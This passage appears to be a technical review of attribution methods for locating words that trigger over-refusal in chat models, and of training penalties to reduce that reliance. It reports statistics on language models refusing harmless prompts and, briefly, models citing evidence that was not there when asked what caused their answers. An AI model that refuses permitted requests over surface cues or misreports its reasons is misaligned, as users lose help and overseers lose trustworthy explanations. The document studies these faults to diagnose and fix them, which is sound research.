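The variables $k$, $p$ and $w$ are 1 when "kill", "poison" and "weeds", respectively, are present and 0 when they are blanked out. The words "without" and "using" have no effect on $F$. The full prompt gives $F=-2+6-1=3$, so the model will probably refuse. A blank prompt gives $F=-2$.

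For the full prompt, $2k+p=3$, well above the cap of 1. A small change in $k$ or $p$ leaves the capped value unchanged, so gradient times input gives both words a score of zero. Removing either word alone also gives a score of zero, because the remaining word is enough to reach the cap.

Integrated gradients raises all the words together from 0 to $\alpha$, so the sum $2k+p$ equals $3\alpha$ and reaches the cap at $\alpha=1/3$. Up to that point the slope is 12 for "kill" and 6 for "poison", which gives scores of $12/3=4$ and $6/3=2$. The Shapley method adds the words one by one in every order. Whichever of the two comes first adds 6 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 3 on average.

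| Word | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Removal | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kill | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| weeds | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| without | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| using | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| poison | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| *Total* | −1 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Deleting "kill" and "poison" together lowers $F$ from 3 to $-3$, and the model answers. Yet two of the four methods, gradient times input and removal, both indicate that no word in the prompt pushes the model towards refusal. Agreement between two methods is therefore only reassuring if they fail for different reasons. Integrated gradients and Shapley values identify the right words but disagree about whether "kill" matters more than "poison".

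### Matching the words that people marked

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these methods on refusals. Its Exaggerated Safety Benchmark (XSB) has 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones, in 12 types. Language models drafted the prompts and people corrected them. Each prompt is labeled with the key words that may cause a refusal.

Yuan and colleagues first ran four models on the safe prompts and judged the answers by hand. Including partial refusals, the refusal rates were 3.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 5.4% for Llama-3.3, 21.1% for DeepSeek-Coder and 27.4% for Qwen2-VL. The paper's text gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, but its results table lists that figure for role-play prompts alone.

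They then checked how well each attribution method picked out the marked words, using Llama-3.1-8B. SHAP had an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients 0.76 and feature ablation 0.71. They don't report how high a token's score had to be for it to count as picked out. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 8.4% of the safe prompts (between 20 and 30), so there were few false refusals to explain.

The larger problem is that these accuracies measure plausibility, not faithfulness. People marked the words that looked likely to cause a refusal, so a program that highlights every word on a list of violent terms could score well without running the model. If a model refused the weeds prompt because of "without", people would still mark "kill" and "poison", and a method that correctly identified "without" would get no credit. The test therefore penalizes a method for finding unexpected cues, which is the main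 reason to use attribution.

Yuan and colleagues used the words that SHAP found in three fixes that need no retraining. One adds an instruction to ignore the words, one has a language model rephrase the prompt to avoid them, and one reduces the attention that the model pays to them. These are the percentages of prompts answered, averaged over four Llama models:

| Fix | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts answered |
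|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 50.3 |
| Ignore-word instruction | 93.0 | 52.6 |
| Rephrasing | 97.7 | 53.3 |
| Attention steering | 95.7 | 61.0 |

Rephrasing has the best balance. It raised the share of safe prompts answered by 7.5 points and the share of unsafe ones by 3 points. Attention steering does more harm than good by this measure. On Llama-2-13B, it raised the share of unsafe prompts answered from 28.5% to 44.0%. It also requires control over the model's internals, although Yuan and colleagues say all three fixes work without access to the parameters.

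Some of these figures don't fit the benchmark. For example, 28.5% isn't a whole number of answers out of 240, but it is exactly 57 out of 200. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts, so the researchers may have used the older set. They also didn't try the fixes on randomly chosen words. Rephrasing might reduce refusals whichever words it targets, so the improvement isn't evidence that SHAP found the cause.

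### Testing against known causes

A stricter test uses a cue that the researchers planted. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They put one actor's name only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. Although the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the misleading name into test reviews lowered accuracy by 33 points. The researchers then checked which attribution methods gave the planted names higher scores than random names.

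Integrated gradients did worst. LIME, which fits a simple model to the results of a thousand or more randomly edited copies of the text, did much better. So did the researchers' own method, head-based token attribution (HTA), which needs only one forward pass. It looks at attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from one token's position to another's:

$$\text{HTA}(i)=\sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{H}} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\cdot \text{LD}\big(x_i^{l-1}W_{VO}^{l,h}\big).$$

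$A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention from the last position $T$ to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The other factor measures how far the information stored at token $i$, $x_i^{l-1}$, favors one label over the other after passing through the head's weights $W_{VO}^{l,h}$. The sum covers only heads with a large effect on the label. Switching these heads off cut the accuracy loss from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point, which is good evidence that the model relied on these heads for the shortcut.

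HTA counts only what attention heads read, so it could miss most of a harm word's effect on refusal. Zhang and colleagues traced how a harm word changes Qwen3.5-4B's internal state just before the answer begins. Heads reading the word directly accounted for 1% of the change, while the late feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, accounted for 73%. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a full stop can score highly because the model has gathered the meaning of the whole sentence there. A template marker after the request could get a misleadingly high score for the same reason.

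Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in 60 failures until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. Their preferred method, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, passes $F$ backwards through the network using rules specific to each kind of layer. With this method they had to mask 1.7 tokens on average, compared with 3.7 with plain gradients. They did not mask random tokens for comparison, and none of the benchmarks tested refusals.

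They also cite an example in which a model used a comma after being told not to. Plain gradients highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while their method highlighted "not allowed" and "commas", which they take as a sign that their method is more faithful. This argument relies on which words seem plausible, but the model broke the rule, so the other words may well have influenced it.

### Near chance on multi-turn conversations

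*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) reports the worst result for gradient methods. It studis conversations in which a model eventually gives an unsafe answer, and tries to locate the user's words that led to it. Its measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen piece of evidence scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of other text, so guessing gets 50%. Scored character by character, integrated gradients got 53.3% and gradient times input got 51.7%. The paper's own model, MTAG-Probe, got 94.4%.

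Their definition of evidence is better than the one in XSB because it rests on behavior. They replaced a stretch of text with neutral wording, reran the conversation, and counted the stretch as evidence if a judge's rating of how unsafe the answer was fell by at least 0.25. Still, much of the gap may come from the design:

- The researchers trained MTAG-Probe on labels made by the same procedure, while the gradient methods had no training.
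- The gradient methods had to explain the average log-likelihood of the whole unsafe reply, with no compliant or refusing alternative subtracted. Much of that number reflects grammar and topic.
- A label covers every character in a stretch, including words like "the". A method that correctly picks out one decisive word loses on all the others.
- About 82% of the scored characters were evidence, so the comparison depends on a small amount of other text from 99 conversations.

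The gradient methods did better at finding the right turn of the conversation than at finding the right words. Gradient times input ranked a correct turn first in 71.6% of cases and integrated gradients in 49.5%, compared with 83.5% for MTAG-Probe. The study examined unsafe answers, and the words that lead a model to comply may be quite unlike those that make it refuse. The results are a good reason not to trust a gradient heat map word by word, but they don't show that gradients fail on refusals.

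Asking a model what caused its answer is not a reliable way to find the cause. When the researchers asked the models that had given the answers to identify the evidence, the models cited evidence in 99.3% of the conversations that contained none.

### Comparing triggers across models

In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used attribution to find the words that trigger refusals, compared these words across 25 models, and wrote new test prompts around them. They report that models from the same family often share triggers. Qwen and Gemma models frequently reacted to "sneak" and to the word fragment "ians", while Llama models had more varied triggers. Words related to theft or insults ranked highly across several families.

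To save computation, Pu and colleagues trained a small classifier, DeBERTa, to predict each chat model's refusals, and applied integrated gradients to the classifier instead of the chat model. These attributions therefore show which words the classifier relies on, and those can differ from the words that drive the chat model's refusals even when the classifier predicts the refusals correctly. All 25 classifiers also started from the same DeBERTa model and were trained on prompts from the same two datasets, which could make their triggers look more alike than those of the chat models.

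Pu and colleagues then divided each score by the token's frequency in English. This removes common words such as "the", but a word that is a thousand times rarer gets a thousand times the weight, so the adjusted score no longer measures how much the token contributed.

Zhang and colleagues instead measured the effect of individual words inside each chat model. The word rankings of seven models correlated with that of Qwen3.5-4B at 0.36 to 0.76, where 1 means an identical order. Triggers found in one model are therefore reasonable guesses for another, but each needs testing on the second model.

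### The deletion test

The most direct check on an attribution is to delete the highest-scoring words and run the model again, with random deletions as a control. When Subramanian and colleagues deleted the 15% of user words that MTAG-Probe ranked highest in the conversations they studied, 84.3% of unsafe final answers became safe. Deleting the same number of random words made 49.5% safe. They did not run this test with the words that the gradient methods chose.

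The unedited prompt needs to be rerun too, because some answers change even when nothing is deleted. Of the 182 unsafe conversations in the test set, only 99 ended in an unsafe answer the second time according to one judge, and 51 according to another. Without the rerun, these changes would have been attributed to the deletions.

Deletion can also change what the user is asking. Zhang and colleagues deleted phrases such as "what steps" and "without getting caught" from 57 harmless prompts that models had refused, which lowered refusal rates by 4 to 50 points depending on the model. Removing "without getting caught" makes a request more innocent, so some of that drop may be justified. Replacing a phrase with a synonym, where one exists, is a fairer test.

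A workable procedure for a set of refused harmless prompts is:

1. Sample at least ten answers to each prompt and record how often the model refuses.
2. Score the tokens with two methods that fail for different reasons, such as integrated gradients and token removal.
3. Take the two or three words with the highest positive scores from each method. Delete each method's words together, and then one at a time, or replace them with synonyms.
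4. Delete the same number of randomly chosen words, and repeat this 19 times with different words. Choose nouns, verbs and adjectives if the suspected words are of those kinds, because deleting "the" is too easy a comparison.
5. Rerun the original prompt alongside the edited ones. Judge whole answers instead of $F$, and count replies that only ask what the user meant as a separate category.

If the attribution scores were meaningless, the chosen words would have a one in 20 chance of lowering refusal more than all 19 random deletions. Short prompts can't provide evidence this strong. The weeds prompt has only ten possible pairs of words, so a method that picked a pair at random would find "kill" and "poison" one time in ten. The test therefore needs to pool results from many prompts.

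The reverse test is to add a suspected word to prompts that the model normally answers. Zhang and colleagues took the ten words their scan had ranked highest and appended them to 20 such prompts. Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate rose by 37 percentage points more than with neutral words. In nearly all of those refusals, however, the model treated the added word as part of the request. An added word should therefore fit the sentence and leave the request harmless, as "kill" does in a question about weeds.

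If the chosen words do no better than random ones, the auditor should discard the heat map, however sensible it looks, because a training penalty based on it would target the wrong words. The cause may be spread over a whole phrase or lie in the template, so the auditor can next try deleting longer stretches or changing the format.

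## Adding an explanation penalty to the training loss

Once deletion tests confirm that a word causes refusals it shouldn't, a developer can add an explanation penalty to the training loss, which is a term that grows with the model's reliance on that word. The method is older than chat models, and almost all the evidence for it comes from classifiers, which only assign labels to images or texts.

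### Right answers and right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, set out the standard version. The designer sets $A_{nd}=1$ if feature $d$ should not matter for training example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log\hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

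Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model assigns to class $k$. The first sum is the ordinary classification loss, and the last is a common way to keep weights small. The middle sum, which is new, squares the rate at which the model's log-probabilities change with each marked feature. It is zero if small changes to the marked features don't change the output.

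Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the slopes of bad features instead of enlarging the slopes of good ones. Even a relevant feature should have a small slope when the model is far from changing its decision, and nobody knows in advance how large the slope ought to be. They also let the mask differ between examples, which matters for refusal because a word that is a poor reason to refuse one request can be a good reason to refuse another.

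Their main test used handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test images, although the same design scored 96% on digits without squares. Penalizing the slopes inside the squares raised accuracy to about 96%.

Results on natural images are weaker. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six methods of this family in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. On their version of the digits task, Ross and colleagues' penalty raised accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8%. None of the six methods improved accuracy on ISIC19, a set of skin lesion photographs, some of which contain colored patches.

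### A worked example

Suppose a model computes a refusal score $s = w_h h + w_c c$ and refuses when $s$ is positive. The intent signal $h$ is $+1$ when the request is clearly harmful, $-1$ when it is clearly harmless and $0$ when the model can't classify it. The cue $c$ is $+1$ if a certain word is present and $-1$ if not.

Half the training prompts are harmful ($y=+1$) and half harmless ($y=-1$). The model can read the intent of 60% of them and is always right when it does. The cue matches the label in 95% of them, whether or not the intent is clear. Squared error makes the problem solvable by hand. The slope of $s$ with respect to the cue is simply $w_c$, so the loss is

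$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - w_h h - w_c c)^2\big] + \lambda w_c^2,$$

and setting its derivatives to zero gives

$$w_c = \frac{0.36}{0.514+\lambda}, \qquad w_h = 1 - 0.9\,w_c.$$

The last column below gives the score for a prompt like the balloon question, which is clearly harmless but contains the cue.

| Training | Cue weight | Intent weight | Score for "balloon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.70 | 0.37 | +0.33 |
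| $\lambda=1$ | 0.24 | 0.79 | −0.55 |
| $\lambda=10$ | 0.03 | 0.97 | −0.93 |
| Cue hidden from model | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Without the penalty, the model refuses the balloon question because the cue influences its output more than the intent does, even though it can detect the intent. With the penalty weight set to $\lambda=1$, the model answers the question.

Now suppose the cue is partly informative and matches the right decision for 70% of the prompts users send. The model trained without a penalty always follows the cue, so it is right 70% of the time. At $\lambda=1$ the model is right on the 60% of prompts with clear intent and on 70% of the rest, or 88% overall. A model without access to the cue has to guess on the unclear prompts and is right 80% of the time, eight points less. A very strong penalty has nearly the same effect as removing the cue. At $\lambda=10$ the unclear prompts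 get scores of plus or minus 0.03, and a little noise would turn those decisions into guesses. If the cue were useless, matching the right decision only 50% of the time, the penalized model and the model without the cue would both be right 80% of the time.

The example is easier than a real case because intent is the only other feature, so the weight taken from the cue can only move there. In a real model, it can move to a second cue that nobody marked. When Friedrich and colleagues penalized the colored patches in the skin photographs, the model's attribution maps highlighted the dark corners of the images, which they had not suspected were a cue.

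### Attribution priors and expected gradients

The penalty doesn't have to use slopes, and it doesn't have to push them to zero. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, wrote the general form:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta;X,y) + \lambda\,\Omega\big(\Phi(\theta,X)\big).$$

$\Phi$ is any attribution method and $\Omega$ is any differentiable function of its scores. Erion and colleagues call $\Omega$ an attribution prior because it expresses a belief about what attributions should look like before anyone sees them. In Ross and colleagues' penalty, $\Phi$ is the slope and $\Omega$ sums the squared slopes over marked features. Erion and colleagues also tried priors that need no list of bad features. One favors similar scores for neighboring pixels, and another favors a few large scores over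 many small ones.

They object to plain slopes because of saturation. In the earlier example "Kill weeds without using poison", the slopes for "kill" and "poison" were both zero, so a penalty on them is also zero and training does not correct the fault.

Their replacement, expected gradients, extends integrated gradients by averaging over many baselines drawn from the training data $D$:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

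To estimate this, the program picks a random training example $x'$ and a random point on the line from $x'$ to $x$, takes the slope there, and multiplies it by the difference between the two inputs. Integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 slopes for every example, but Erion and colleagues found that one random draw per training step was enough for a penalty, because the errors average out over many steps.

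In the weeds example, with a blank prompt as the baseline, the slope for "kill" is 12 on the first third of the line and 0 on the rest, so a single draw gives 12 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. The average score is still 4, but a penalty that squares single draws averages $12^2/3 = 48$ instead of $4^2 = 16$, because it also includes the variance of the draws. A value of $\lambda$ tuned with many draws will therefore be too large with one.

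Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, raise a related problem. A network's slope can be small at a training example and large right beside it, so training can satisfy the penalty at that point without removing the reliance. They penalize the largest slope within a distance $\epsilon$ of the example, moving only the marked features $m$:

$$\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|.$$

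Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so they approximate it, for example with a few steps of search for a bad point. One of their datasets consists of film reviews with a planted cue. On the group of reviews where each model did worst, accuracy was 0.1% for an ordinary model, 64.7% with Ross and colleagues' penalty and 83.0% with the search. The standard deviations across runs were 19.7 and 12.3 points for the two penalties respectively, so one successful run is little evidence that a penalty works reliably.

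### What gradients of gradients cost

Ordinary training needs to know how the loss changes with the weights. A slope penalty also needs to know how the slope changes with the weights:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial e}\right)^2 = 2\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial e}\cdot\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial\theta\,\partial e}.$$

The program runs the model forwards, then backwards to get the slope, recording every operation in the backward pass. It then runs backwards through that record. This takes extra memory and time. The model's attention code also needs to support second derivatives, and fast versions often don't.

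The added training time depends mostly on how many gradients the penalty needs for each example. Erion and colleagues cite a text classifier that took up to 30 times as long to train when the penalty used integrated gradients. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) report the largest figure in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. Training their image classifier took about 130 times as long using expected gradients with 32 baselines as it did using their own attribution method, which needs one backward pass. This figure compares two penalties, so it doesn't give the slowdown relative to ordinary training.

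They chose 32 because a penalty based on expected gradients needed about that many baselines to match theirs on a medical prediction task. Using one baseline took less computation but was less effective. Their method gets the exact integrated gradients from a single gradient, but only in networks where doubling the input doubles the output. They build such networks by removing the constant terms from each layer of an image classifier. The attention layers of a chat model don't have this property, so the shortcut doesn't work there.

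Comparing the model's scores with and without a word avoids second derivatives, because training only has to differentiate two ordinary outputs. The closest precedent for refusal uses this method.

### Hate-speech classifiers that react to group names

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) addressed classifiers that flagged harmless sentences for containing words such as "Muslim", "gay" or "black". This error closely resembles over-refusal. The words are common in hate speech and usually harmless elsewhere, but a classifier needs them to recognize who is under attack.

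Their main training set had 24,353 posts from the social network Gab, of which 2,027 were hateful. To find the cue words, they trained a simple linear classifier on word counts and picked 25 group names from its most heavily weighted words. They then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model often used for classification, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha\sum_{w\,\in\,x\cap S}\phi(w)^2, \qquad \phi(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x_\delta}\big[s(x)-s(x\setminus w)\big].$$

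$\mathcal{L}'$ is the ordinary loss, $S$ is the list of group names, and $s$ is the score for "hate" minus the score for "not hate". Sampling and occlusion (SOC) computes $\phi(w)$ by using a language model to rewrite the words around the group name several times, blanking out the name in each version, and averaging how far $s$ falls. A simpler version, occlusion (OC), skips the rewriting and blanks out the name in the original post.

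The rewriting helps with backup cues. In the weeds prompt, blanking out "kill" changes nothing while "poison" is present, so the OC penalty is zero. If a rewriting happens to drop "poison", blanking out "kill" does change the output, and SOC can penalize it.

Kennedy and colleagues tested the classifier on 1,586 other Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the group names. They assumed the articles were free of hate speech, so accuracy on the articles is the share that the classifier did not flag. The table gives means and standard deviations over 10 runs. F1 combines recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged, with the share of flagged posts that were hateful.

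| Method | F1 on Gab | Recall on Gab | Accuracy on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 66.8 ± 7.0 | 77.8 ± 4.8 |
| Group names removed | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 60.1 ± 6.6 | 89.8 ± 3.8 |
| OC penalty, $\alpha=0.1$ | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 69.7 ± 3.6 | 89.4 ± 4.3 |
| SOC penalty, $\alpha=0.1$ | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 69.0 ± 3.0 | 83.2 ± 5.0 |
| SOC penalty, $\alpha=1.0$ | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 69.4 ± 3.8 | 90.1 ± 2.6 |

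Removing the names makes the model flag fewer news articles but miss more hateful posts, much as hiding the cue did in the worked example. The strong SOC penalty does equally well on the news articles and scores about three points higher on Gab, a difference of roughly two and a half standard errors. Compared with plain BERT, it cuts the share of flagged articles from 22% to 10% and lowers F1 by about one point, which is within the noise. The weak SOC penalty has the best F1, but its lead over plain BERT is also within the noise, and it reduces the share of flagged articles by less than half as much as the strong penalty.

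Gains were smaller with Stormfront, a set of sentences from a white supremacist forum. Plain BERT trained on Stormfront already scored 92.3% on the news articles, and the strong SOC penalty raised this to 95.4% with almost no change in F1. When Kennedy and colleagues trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, the strong penalty lowered F1 from 42.8 to 39.2. When they trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, it raised F1 from 53.8 to 56.8, though the results varied widely.

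Each pass through the training data took five minutes for plain BERT, about two and a half times as long with OC and four times as long with SOC.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran most of this with the original code. Their Gab scores were lower throughout, but the pattern is similar:

| Method | F1 on Gab | Accuracy on news |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 60.1 ± 7.1 | 70.5 ± 4.7 |
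| Group names removed | 57.8 ± 3.6 | 84.4 ± 3.2 |
| OC penalty, $\alpha=0.1$ | 56.5 ± 7.2 | 90.2 ± 1.1 |
| SOC penalty, $\alpha=0.1$ | 64.2 ± 3.4 | 74.6 ± 5.7 |

They did not rerun the strong SOC penalty on Gab, so nobody has confirmed the results in the most useful row of the original table. They did run it on Stormfront, and accuracy on the news was 90.9%, compared with 91.9% for plain BERT.

Their written conclusions don't match these numbers. They say they reproduced the improvement on Stormfront, but their table shows no improvement there on the news articles. They also say that on Gab they could not reproduce the gain in recall over removing the names, but their table shows a ten-point gain. Their reported 15-point rise in F1 on a set of Twitter posts looks unreliable. The three standard deviations beside it are identical to those that Kennedy and colleagues printed for Stormfront,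 which suggests a copying error.

The study is decent evidence that a penalty can reduce false alarms while sacrificing less than deleting the words does. That evidence comes from one small model and one dataset where the effect is large.

### Penalizing whatever scores highly

Kennedy and colleagues needed a list of words. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, tried to do without one. In each text, their method flags the quarter of tokens with the largest attributions and penalizes those attributions:

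$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}} a_i^2 + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{CCL}.$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the set of flagged tokens and $a_i$ is gradient times input. The last term, which made little difference, penalizes the model for representing a text differently after a language model has replaced the flagged tokens.

They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to judge whether texts were positive or negative. They trained it on texts from three of four sources (film reviews, product reviews, hotel reviews and Twitter) and tested it on the fourth. They measured the gap between its F1 on the training sources and its F1 on the new one.

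On Twitter, the hardest case, the gap was 0.244 with flagged tokens and 0.261 with random ones. With eight runs each, the difference is a little under two standard errors. On film and product reviews, random tokens worked very slightly better. Rival methods that don't use attribution had gaps of 0.238 to 0.264 on Twitter, and the researchers say the best of these are statistically indistinguishable from their own method.

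A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model generalizes better, because the gap also shrinks when the model gets worse on its training sources. A method called Fish had a slightly larger gap (0.247) than the attribution penalty, but their F1 scores on Twitter were almost the same, at 0.707 for Fish and 0.706 for the penalty. The paper also doesn't test a plain RoBERTa trained on the same three sources, so it can't show that the penalty beats ordinary training.

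Flagging tokens by attribution alone treats the words a model relies on most as the wrong ones. In a film review, however, "terrible" should have a high attribution. The method flags a quarter of the tokens in every text, even when the text has no spurious cue, so in practice it pushes the model to spread its reliance over many words. This could help if spurious cues are concentrated in a few tokens and real evidence is spread out. But in "How can I kill a person?", the evidence is "kill" and "person", and a well-trained model should give them the highest attributions. A refusal penalty built this way might therefore weaken correct refusals.

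Harkare and colleagues had first hoped to use attributions to predict where a model would fail. They measured how far a model's average attributions shifted between sources, in three ways, and compared the shift with the gap. The correlations were 0.21, 0.007 and 0.04, so the shift predicted almost nothing about where a model would fail.

### Applying the penalty to a chat model's refusals

No published study appears to train a chat model's refusals with a gradient-attribution penalty. Recent work on attribution priors still uses small classifiers. For example, *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains them to match attributions drawn partly from a larger model.

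Work on over-refusal takes other approaches. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) weights each harmful example by its similarity to over-refused prompts. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes how updates from harmful examples make a model more likely to refuse harmless prompts. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) is the most similar in form. It adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss of a generative model, but computes that penalty from a probe on internal activations. The method below is therefore a proposal that combines the classifier results with the arithmetic of refusal.

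A reasonable first version adds an occlusion penalty to the usual mixture of refusals and helpful answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} + \frac{\lambda}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\;\sum_{i\in M(x)}\big[F(x)-F(x_{i\to r})\big]^2.$$

Here $B$ is the set of annotated prompts in the batch, $M(x)$ is the set of marked words in prompt $x$, and $x_{i\to r}$ is the same prompt with word $i$ replaced by a neutral word $r$. The gradient version replaces the bracket with $(e_i-e_r)\cdot\partial F/\partial e_i$, a linear estimate of the same change. The occlusion version measures the effect of actually replacing the word, needs no second derivatives, and is closer to what Kennedy and colleagues tested. When either of two marked words can produce the same effect without the other, the program should replace both at once.

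**Target score.** $F$ is the log-probability of a refusal opening minus that of a compliant one. Other scores may look equivalent but fade at the wrong moment. If refusing and complying are the only two outcomes and $p$ is the probability of refusal, the slope of each score is the slope of $F$ times a factor:

| Score | Factor | At $p=0.5$ | At $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusal | $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.01 |
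| Loss on a harmful prompt | $p-1$ | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| Summed log-probabilities | $1-2p$ | 0 | −0.98 |
| $F$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Harkare and colleagues penalize the slope of the loss. Because the penalty squares the slope, it is about a ten-thousandth as strong as a penalty on the slope of $F$ once a model refuses a harmful prompt with 99% probability, even if the refusal rests entirely on a cue. Ross and colleagues use the slope of the summed log-probabilities, which stays large for confident decisions but falls to zero at 50%, where a model is undecided.

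The mask $M(x)$ should contain only words that have passed a deletion test. A phrase like "can you help me" can be included wherever it occurs. A word like "kill" should be included only where the request is harmless, and its replacement should keep the request harmless. Developers who have harmless prompts containing such words can also simply train on them with helpful answers, so the penalty is worth using only if it works better than that.

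The mask doesn't have to be complete. Friedrich and colleagues marked only part of each gray square and got nearly the same improvement on the digits as with full masks (19.6 points against 19.9). On similar images of clothing, the improvement was 24.2 points with partial masks and 31.1 with full ones. They also found that a few dozen annotated images were enough for Ross and colleagues' penalty. Ghitu and colleagues got good results with masks on 20% of their training examples. Cues in text are harder to mark out than squares, so a text mask may need wider coverage.

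Marking the right words and rewarding attention to them is riskier. *Hybrid Attribution Priors* reports that standard attribution methods favor keywords shared by similar classes, such as "alarm" in requests to set an alarm and requests to check one. For refusal, the keyword shared by harmful and harmless requests would often be a violent word.

Cross-validation on ordinary held-out data fails to find a good penalty strength $\lambda$, because that data contains the same cue. In the worked example, the squared error on such data rises from 0.15 without a penalty to 0.26 at $\lambda=1$, so a developer who minimized it would choose no penalty. Ross and colleagues instead set $\lambda$ so that the penalty and the ordinary loss are of similar size at the start of training. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference in their test, but with a much larger $\lambda$ the penalty overwhelmed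 the ordinary loss and the model's predictions were no better than guesses.

That gives a starting point, but the final choice should come from minimal pairs in which the cue and the harm disagree, with a limit on how many more harmful prompts the model may answer. The limit matters. When Erion and colleagues accepted any $\lambda$ that kept test accuracy within 10% of the ordinary model's, their model for one image dataset became more resistant to noise, but its accuracy fell from 93% to 85%. With a 1% limit, the gain in resistance was modest. Few developers would accept an eight-point drop in how often a model refuses harmful requests.

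**Layer.** The gradient version should use the slope with respect to the input embeddings, where each vector belongs to one token. In deeper layers, the vector at a template marker may already summarize the whole request, so penalizing it would discourage the model from understanding the request. At the last layer, the first token of the answer depends only on the vector at the last position, so the slope at every earlier position is exactly zero and the penalty has no effect on the words of the prompt. Harkare and colleagues use the last layer, which can work in a classifier only if the classifier reads the final vectors of all the tokens.

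Which weights to update is a separate choice. Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, reduced over-refusal by fine-tuning a single layer, using the model's activations instead of a penalty on words. Updating a small part of the model may therefore be enough, and it limits the damage if the penalty has unintended effects.

**Schedule.** Gradient starvation is a reason to start the penalty early, before a cue has made the model confident. A later penalty can still work, because reducing the model's reliance on the cue raises the loss, and the model can then start learning about intent again. Friedrich and colleagues switched their penalties on after 50 passes through the data, when the models already relied on the squares, and the models recovered with four of the six methods. With Ross and colleagues' penalty, accuracy dropped sharply at first. A developer repairing a finished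 chat model should therefore raise $\lambda$ gradually and test refusals of harmful prompts throughout training.

Every batch should contain some annotated prompts. In one of Ross and colleagues' experiments, a network needed about 1,000 annotated examples to switch from one rule to another when the examples were scattered at random, but only 50 when every batch included some.

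## Checking whether a penalty changed the model or only its explanation

When an explanation penalty falls during training, the attribution to the marked words has become small, but the model may still refuse because of those words. The weeds example showed that words can cause a refusal even when their gradients are zero, and training with a gradient penalty can push a model towards that state.

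### How the penalty can fall while the cue keeps its effect

Let $c$ describe one position in the prompt, with $c=0$ for a neutral word and $c=1$ for the cue. Suppose the model's refusal score is

$$F(c) = -3 + \frac{6}{1+e^{-k(c-1/2)}}.$$

This is a smooth step between about $-3$, where the model answers, and about $+3$, where it refuses. The number $k$ sets how steep the step is. Real prompts only have $c=0$ or $c=1$, because no word lies halfway between "inflate" and "blow up". A gradient penalty penalizes the squared slope at $c=1$.

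| Steepness $k$ | Slope at the cue | Penalty | Fall in $F$ when the neutral word replaces the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.52 | 6.35 | 4.57 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 5.92 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.00003 | 6.00 |

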